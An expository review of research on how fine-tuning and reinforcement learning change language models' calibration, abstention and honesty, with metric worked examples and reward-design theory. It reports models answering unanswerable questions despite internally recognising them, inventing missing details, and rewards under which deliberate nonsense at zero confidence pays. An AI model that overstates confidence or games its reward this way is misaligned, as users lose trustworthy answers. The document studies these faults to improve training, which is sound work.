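# Honesty and calibration objectives added to the domain fine-tuning of language models

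## What calibration, abstention and honesty mean, and how they are measured

Domain fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on material from one field or task, such as medical exam questions. It usually makes the model more accurate in that field, but it can also make the model overconfident and less likely to answer "I don't know". For instance, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that stated confidence generally matched correctness less well after fine-tuning. Researchers have responded by adding a second term to the training objective that rewards accurate confidence, justified abstention or truthful answers, while the main term trains the model on the domain. Whether the added term works depends on which of these properties is meant and how it is measured.

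### How training changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights so that some tokens become more probable and others less.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies example answers, and the loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token in those answers. The loss doesn't measure whether the model could have reached an answer from what it learned earlier, so an update makes the answer more likely either way.

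Preference training works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. The paper introduces direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Both methods train the model to match the raters' preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) warns that preference data can give too much weight to a supportive or confident tone and too little to accuracy.

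Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check, which usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being correct therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing.

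Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A trainer can combine it with any of these methods. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. In the standard low-rank settings, LoRA learned the new domain less well but kept more of the model's performance elsewhere. An experiment that combines LoRA with an honesty term therefore has to separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of the honesty term.

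Many training recipes also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. In RLHF the quantity to maximise is

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, and β sets how tightly the penalty holds the trained model to it. In practice the trainer samples answers from the model in training, takes each answer's log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under the reference, and averages the differences.

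### Four properties that can come apart

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. For a language model, "confidence" may mean the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer (token-probability confidence) or the figure it gives when asked how confident it is (verbalised confidence). Abstention, which is separate from calibration, means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. Truthfulness concerns whether the answers themselves are true.

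Suppose a model answers 100 questions about doses of real drugs. It gives each answer a token probability of about 0.6, and 60 answers are right, so its token probabilities are well calibrated on these questions. But when asked how sure it is, it always writes "95%", so its verbalised confidence is 35 percentage points too high. Even with calibrated token probabilities, 40 of its 100 answers are false. If a user then asks about a drug that does not exist and the model supplies a dose, it has failed to abstain. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would make no false claims, but it would be useless.

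Most of this literature defines honesty by how a model's confidence and abstention relate to what it knows. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, call a model honest if it answers a question when it knows the answer and acknowledges when it does not. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, divide honesty into self-knowledge, the ability to tell what the model knows from what it does not, and self-expression, the ability to convey that knowledge faithfully in its output. A model that repeats a false claim it learned in training is untruthful, but its self-expression may still be faithful.

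The distinction between self-knowledge and self-expression affects the choice of remedy. Training has to rebuild self-knowledge if fine-tuning destroys it, but a much smaller repair may be enough if only self-expression suffers. The two can diverge. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose internal activations carry a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is nearly unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence.

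### Scoring confidence

For each answer, all the usual measures require a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right (1) or wrong (0).

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

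Take ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9, and three of those are right. Five have confidence 0.6, and three of those are right too.

- ECE: the bin at 0.9 has accuracy 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The bin at 0.6 has no gap. Each holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.
- Brier score: at 0.9, three right answers contribute 0.01 each and two wrong ones 0.81 each, which makes 1.65. At 0.6, three right answers contribute 0.16 each and two wrong ones 0.36 each, which makes 1.20. The sum, 2.85, divided by ten gives 0.285.
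- AUROC: six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the lower in 6, and the same in 12. That gives (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5.

The ECE of 0.15 shows that the model is overconfident on average, and the bins show that the problem is at the top of the confidence range. The model's confidence is also useless for choosing between answers, which shows up in the AUROC but not in the ECE. Both faults affect the Brier score, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Here 0.24 of the 0.285 would remain even if the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, the correct average, and the other 0.045 comes from overconfidence. Three variations show how far the measures can disagree.

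| Answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| Same answers, confidence 0.6 throughout | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Same answers, 0.99 when right and 0.95 when wrong | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.361 | 1.0 |
| Many random guesses among four options, confidence 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.5 |

The random guesser has zero ECE because it is right 25% of the time and its confidence is 25%, but its answers are useless. It also has the best Brier score in the table, because it is easier to predict whether an answer is correct when 75% of answers are wrong than when 60% are right. A fall in ECE or Brier score after training therefore means little without a check of accuracy. In the row with an AUROC of 1, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A user could discard every wrong answer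 by setting a threshold at 0.97, but would be badly misled by taking "95%" at face value.

ECE also varies with the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They urge researchers to state which kind of confidence they are testing, since users normally see only the text. The kind of confidence tested can change the result a great deal. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for verbalised confidence on the same questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction on a multiple-choice test in African languages (0.429 against 0.561) and almost no gap in English.

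Whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can depend on the prompt, even when the answers are identical. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Across five models and four datasets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning therefore requires using the same prompt both times, and results from papers that use different prompts are hard to compare.

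### Scoring abstention

The simplest measure of abstention is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, which is the share of them that the model declines. A model that declines every question scores 100%, so Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, also report this rate minus the refusal rate on answerable questions. A model that declines 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and 20 of 100 answerable ones scores +70 points on this second measure. One that declines 95 and 93 scores +2, although it declines more of the unanswerable questions.

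Another common measure, the F1 score, combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. It is a less reliable measure of discrimination than the difference in refusal rates, because a model that refuses everything still gets an F1 of about 67% on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In the results of Shi and colleagues on FalseQA, a set of questions with true and false premises, one method for restoring honesty raised the fine-tuned model's F1 from 56.51% to 67.05%. It also cut the difference in refusal rates from 23.34 points to 2.28, so by that measure the model lost most of its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

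These scores also depend on what counts as unanswerable. *BeHonest* (2024) includes questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humanity will discover alien life. A model can learn to recognise such questions by their style. It is harder for a model to recognise an ordinary factual question that it cannot answer itself, but this is closer to what a doctor or lawyer would need. To find such questions, researchers sample several answers from the model and treat a question as unknown if too few of them are right. To measure over-refusal, Yang and colleagues take the questions the model answered correctly before honesty training and calculate the share it declines afterwards.

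### The added term and its rivals

Most of the proposed remedies have the same general form:

total loss = task loss + weight × added term

The task loss trains the model on the domain. The added term, or auxiliary objective, penalises the fault that the trainer wants to prevent, and its weight sets how much that penalty counts relative to the task loss. If the weight is too small, the term has no effect; if it is too large, the model may learn the domain poorly or learn to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is a reward minus a penalty. Damani and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence and that outcome. A correct answer at confidence 0.9 therefore scores 0.99, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 at confidence 0.9 and −0.01 at confidence 0.1. The squared difference is the Brier score. It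 is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

A KL penalty fits the same formula, but it acts on all of the model's behaviour. For example, the reference model might give a probability of 0.6 to claims of a kind that turn out true 30% of the time. If fine-tuning raises this to 0.9, the KL divergence is 0.23. If fine-tuning corrects it to 0.3, the divergence is 0.18, so the penalty discourages the correction almost as strongly as the error. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 at 0.9, 0.30 at 0.6 and 0.21 at 0.3, so reducing it moves the probability towards the accurate figure from either side. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out more generally that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes, but not in which direction.

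Because a KL penalty does not target particular behaviours, it can protect ones that nobody thought to list. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model's performance fell on unrelated benchmarks. In their language-model experiments, a fitted curve explained 71% of the variation. They measured benchmark performance, not calibration, so the result applies to calibration only if it worsens in the same way. If it does, and the original model was well calibrated, staying close to that model may preserve most of what a targeted term is meant to protect. If the original model was already overconfident, the fine-tuned model would remain so.

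Temperature scaling takes even less compute, since it leaves the weights unchanged. After training, it divides every logit by a single number, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers confidence, but the top answer stays the same because the order of the logits does not change. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, chose the temperature that gave the correct answers in held-out data the highest likelihood, a calculation that takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on one image classifier. Results on text classifiers were less consistent, with ECE falling from 8.0% to 4.1% on one news dataset but rising slightly on another where it was already below 1%.

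If each of the ten questions in the worked example had two options, the best-fitting temperature would be about 4.7, which would lower the confidence of 0.9 to 0.61 and that of 0.6 to 0.52. ECE would fall from 0.15 to about 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.285 to 0.243. AUROC would stay at 0.5 because scaling keeps the two groups in the same order. Temperature scaling corrects the general level of confidence but does not help identify which answers are wrong. It also does not teach a model to write "60%" instead of "95%", or to decline a question.

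Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions the model will face. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, and that calibration should therefore be built into training. Within a single domain, and for token probabilities alone, adding a term to the training objective is worthwhile only if it does better than temperature scaling, which takes almost no compute. An added term is more useful when the questions differ from the labelled examples, when users read only the model's words, or when the model should not answer.

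## Measurements before and after fine-tuning: what happens to confidence and abstention

The most direct evidence of how training affects honesty comes from testing a model before and after training, with nothing added to the objective to protect its calibration. Researchers first did this with RLHF, and the earliest result suggested that temperature scaling might be enough to restore calibration.

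### Early results on RLHF

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Before RLHF, the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. After RLHF, the models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations. On a two-option question, this lowers a confidence of 95% to 76% and one of 99% to 86%. Because the same temperature worked for all three evaluations, RLHF had apparently sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly. The authors called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration beyond what a temperature can fix.

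OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration after post-training (all the training that follows the initial training on text) widely known by publishing calibration plots from before and after it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that RLHF damages calibration even where accuracy is maintained. Across the multiple-choice exams OpenAI used, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so a general loss of knowledge can't explain the change in calibration, although scores on individual exams changed considerably in both directions. *DiCal* (2026) reports the same contrast in a newer open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is well calibrated on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before post-training, while its post-trained versions are markedly overconfident.

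Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF also generally worsened the token-probability calibration of Llama-70B. They then asked the chat version, Llama-2-70B-Chat, to state its confidence as a number, and compared this with how often it gave the same answer across ten samples. The stated confidence was better calibrated on TriviaQA (ECE of 0.071, against 0.151 for the sampled confidence) and on science exam questions (0.196 against 0.266), but hardly better on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (0.386 against 0.405).

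Temperature scaling improved the sampled confidence much less than it had for Kadavath and colleagues, lowering ECE from 0.151 to 0.124 on TriviaQA and from 0.405 to 0.361 on TruthfulQA. The measurement method may partly explain this, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is exactly 1, which no temperature can lower. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a single temperature will always undo the damage to calibration.

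### Was it RLHF?

A chat model usually goes through supervised instruction tuning, which trains it on example instructions and responses, before RLHF. Comparing it with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of both stages. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured the two effects separately on LLaMA-7B, using three tasks: predicting the next word of ordinary text, completing the names of entities in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions.

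Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration with each further pass over the data, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, harmed calibration more than an equally large sample of OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. A suspected reason is that Alpaca's examples are too alike. With LoRA, calibration error often rose by only about 0.001 over further passes, while full fine-tuning visibly worsened calibration.

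When Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, ECE showed no significant further rise, even after three passes. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because the model had already lost calibration before RLHF started. It is weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless. The RLHF stage used LoRA, which had limited the damage in the supervised stage, and the answers were ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people. The experiment may therefore have missed some of the pressure of full-scale RLHF, including the higher scores that many reward models give to confident wording.

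### One model, three kinds of training

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems, each with a different method.

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the correct answer.
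- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote its own solutions and received a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct.
- **On-policy distillation.** The model wrote its own solutions, and the larger model supplied a target distribution for every token in them.

Li and colleagues measured confidence by taking the 20 most probable next tokens at each step and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The average is high when one token holds nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very improbable. It isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). They tested whether confidence is higher where the model is right, which they call calibration but is actually ranking.

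They measured confidence at three points. Before reasoning, they read the model's confidence at the first token and checked whether it was higher for problems the model went on to solve, counting a problem as solved if the most common of its sampled answers was correct. During reasoning, they cut off solutions whose confidence fell too low. After reasoning, they sampled 256 solutions per problem and compared a plain majority vote with a vote among the most confident tenth.

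| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

All three methods improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount, but they affected its confidence very differently. Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learned model was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve. Given one problem it would solve and one it would not, it was more confident on the wrong one about two times in three. Its confidence was still informative, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than that of any other model in the comparison. After reasoning, the same model had the most useful confidence of the four.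 Filtering by confidence raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, but lowered the supervised model's by 5.4 points and the distilled model's by 5.0.

The confidence curves help explain this. In the reinforcement-learned model, correct and incorrect solutions began with almost the same confidence and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, confidence was informative early on, but later the model was more confident in its incorrect solutions. The supervised model kept a steady confidence gap between correct and incorrect solutions while it was writing, which made its confidence useful for stopping bad attempts early. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when the researchers kept only 30% of the tokens. However, the gap largely disappeared when confidence was averaged over whole solutions.

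The averages can mislead because each gives equal weight to four tests, three of which are small. The AMC 2023 test has 40 problems, and the reinforcement-learned model solved 87% of them, so its AUROC there (0.180) depends on about five unsolved problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the order of the four models before reasoning is the same as in the averages (0.613, 0.580, 0.255 and 0.734), and confidence filtering still helps the reinforcement-learned model, by 3.5 points. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on the small tests, although the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and only from mathematics.

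Reinforcement learning affected calibration unevenly, leaving the model worst at judging beforehand whether it could solve a problem and best at judging its finished solutions. In earlier work, Kadavath and colleagues found probabilities that were too high overall. Adjusting the temperature can lower them, but it cannot correct a ranking that runs backwards. Someone adding a term to the training objective has to decide which confidence to protect. A system that passes hard questions to a human before answering depends on confidence before reasoning. A system that picks among several finished answers depends on confidence after reasoning, which reinforcement learning already improved without an added term.

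### Abstention after reasoning training

The evidence on abstention is more consistent, and most of it is discouraging. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have answers that have changed since training, or leave out essential information. A typical question of the last kind asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

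The main measure was recall, the share of questions the model should not have answered outright on which it abstained. Hedged replies, partial replies and requests for clarification all counted as abstaining. A second language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

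The researchers measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint for every stage. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, but supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. The last stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, lowered recall.

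They also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, made it more accurate but did not make it abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the model often made one up and then solved the problem.

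The 24% is the most quoted figure from this work, but it is an average over just two pairs of models, as Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. Both reasoning models in those pairs were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, so the figure is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning, which comes instead from the Tülu checkpoints.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding correct answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models ended at 1% or below. The models were not good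 at declining to answer before training, and they lost most of what ability they had.

The loss can also spread beyond the training material. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools that were not available.

### A remedy through the training data

Shi and colleagues also tried a remedy that adds no term to the loss. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, made by having another model, o3-mini, delete or obscure key information in ordinary problems. For the unanswerable problems, the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. For ordinary problems, it was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal. The table shows results after standard training, then with the 10% mixture.

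| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths (UMWP) | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy, competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
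| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

For the three larger models, refusals rose far above the level before training, while accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points on school mathematics and 3 to 8 points on the competition problems. The smallest model barely learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics until such problems made up 30% of the mixture. Over-refusal can therefore hardly explain its 10-point drop on the competition test, which has only 40 problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems substantially reduced accuracy for some models. When half the problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

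The factual results are the most striking but the least secure. A model that had seen only unanswerable mathematics refused up to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which the authors take as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they reported no results on answerable factual questions, so the model may have been refusing factual questions whether or not it could answer them. The accuracy figures rule this out for mathematics, since a model that gets 85% of answerable problems right can have refused at most 15% of them. Training probably also rewarded some refusals of solvable problems, because about 13% of the altered problems from o3-mini were faulty when two of the authors checked 300 from each candidate model.

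### How rarely models hedge

A model can also hedge, which falls between a flat answer and a refusal, with wording such as "I think", "probably" or "I'm not certain, but". In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) examined how well such wording matches a model's own uncertainty, in 16 models and on 10 datasets. They sampled 20 further answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the first as the model's internal confidence. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and decisiveness, with all levels of confidence counting equally. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5, however often it is right.

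Without a special prompt, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and their wording was almost fully decisive even when the model's samples disagreed widely. Asking for uncertainty helped somewhat, raising the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. Those averages are inflated, however, because the best prompt was chosen after seeing the scores.

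The figures don't suggest that post-training caused this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.45 as a base model and 0.51 after instruction tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.47 to 0.52. Across the Tülu stages, the unprompted scores were 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.40 after DPO and 0.38 after RLVR. Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness rose through these stages, but the rise (0.52, 0.53, 0.55) appears only with the best prompts, so the later stages may have made the model better at following a request to hedge. Hedging was poor both before and after post-training, so a method that only preserved the original behaviour, such as a KL penalty, would not produce good hedging.

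### Separating the causes

Most before-and-after comparisons change several things at once. When Tülu 3 moves from DPO to RLVR, the algorithm, the reward and the training questions all change. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward suppresses abstention in that stage, and that a shortage of incomplete questions in the training data suppresses it during supervised fine-tuning, but comparing their checkpoints cannot test either suspicion. Li and colleagues used the same problems for all three of their models, but two learned from a stronger teacher and the third, trained with reinforcement learning, did not.

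Experiments that vary only the data are more informative here. Shi and colleagues kept the algorithm but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, and one model's refusal rate rose from 8% to 85%. So reinforcement learning does not have to suppress abstention, but it does when every training problem has an answer, because refusing is then never rewarded. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the choice of instruction data changed how much calibration a model lost. Learning facts that are new to the model may also make it less likely to say "I don't know".

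Some of the change seen after fine-tuning may come from how confidence and abstention are measured. Zhu and colleagues saw MMLU calibration improve during the first pass of some training runs, possibly because the model had learned to follow the question format. Chat formatting can also affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box. A model that wrote "the problem lacks information" would have counted as failing to refuse, so part of the measured drop in refusals could come from the model following the prompt less closely. AbstentionBench used much broader marking criteria and also found a drop, so strict marking is unlikely to be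 the full explanation.

A fall in abstention also doesn't show whether the model no longer recognizes unanswerable questions or still recognizes them without saying so. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise describes reasoning models that internally recognize that a problem can't be solved but answer it anyway.

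Outsiders can't make these comparisons for the most widely used models, because developers rarely release the checkpoints from before and after each stage. Developers could publish the results themselves, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration. The researchers present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Ravikumar writes that honesty training has narrowed the gap in deployed models, but without published calibration figures, nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

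## Theory: which objectives make honest confidence the best strategy

Reinforcement learning makes models stop writing "I don't know" when no training question rewards that reply. We can predict this from the reward alone, because it determines which behaviour has the highest expected score. Calculating expected scores can also identify rewards under which honest confidence scores highest, and similar-looking rewards under which deliberately wrong answers do.

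### Why guessing beats abstaining

Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being correct scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the question. If a finite list of plausible responses includes a correct one, at least one response on the list must have a positive chance of being correct, so abstaining is never optimal.

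Their paper is about benchmarks, but most benchmarks score answers the same way the usual training reward does. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The remedy is to give partial credit, t, for abstaining. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves the best strategy unchanged and gives an equivalent rule: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then

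p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. With a 0.8 chance it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The rule is much older than language models: Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, credit the threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

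*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk, while a quiz game and a drug reference need different ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question. When they did this with four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Training with stated thresholds doesn't necessarily fix this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early experiment that drew a random threshold for each training example. The model's refusal rate hardly responded to the threshold in the prompt.

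### Rewarding accuracy and stated confidence together

An answer under the threshold rule reveals only that the model's confidence is above t. The correctness-minus-Brier reward of Damani and colleagues, which they call RLCR, asks for the confidence itself. At stated confidence c, it is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. With success probability p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

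The term (c − p)² is the penalty for misreporting confidence. It is zero only when the stated confidence c equals the true success probability p, so honest reporting gives the highest expected reward, p². Since p² rises with p, a more accurate answer always has a higher expected reward when confidence is reported honestly. At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. With a better answer at p = 0.8, stating 80% raises the expected reward to 0.64.

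The reward is also higher when confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy half of the questions right and 30% of the hard half. Stating 60% confidence every time would give an ECE of zero and an expected reward of 0.36. Stating 90% on the easy half and 30% on the hard half raises the expected reward to 0.45.

Damani and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that give λ points for a correct answer and subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Honest confidence is optimal exactly when the penalty is a proper scoring rule. Greater accuracy never lowers the expected reward if, at every confidence level c, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most λ. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which reaches its maximum of 1 at zero confidence. Damani and colleagues use λ = 1, the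 smallest value that meets this condition.

This leaves little incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the success probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. A model that states zero confidence earns nothing even when its answer is right. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the expected reward becomes p + p², and the step from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.11.

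### How a small change makes wrong answers pay

Increasing the weight of the calibration term instead can break the guarantee. If the trainer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model can always get a reward of 0 by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence, which is better than the −0.12 it would average from an honest attempt at p = 0.3.

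The log score causes the same problem, although it is also a proper scoring rule. It subtracts −ln c from the reward for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) from the reward for a wrong one. An honest attempt has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which stays below zero until p reaches about 0.65. A model with an even chance of being right loses 0.19 on average by trying. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range of p where the expected reward is negative but cannot eliminate it, because the log penalty on a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

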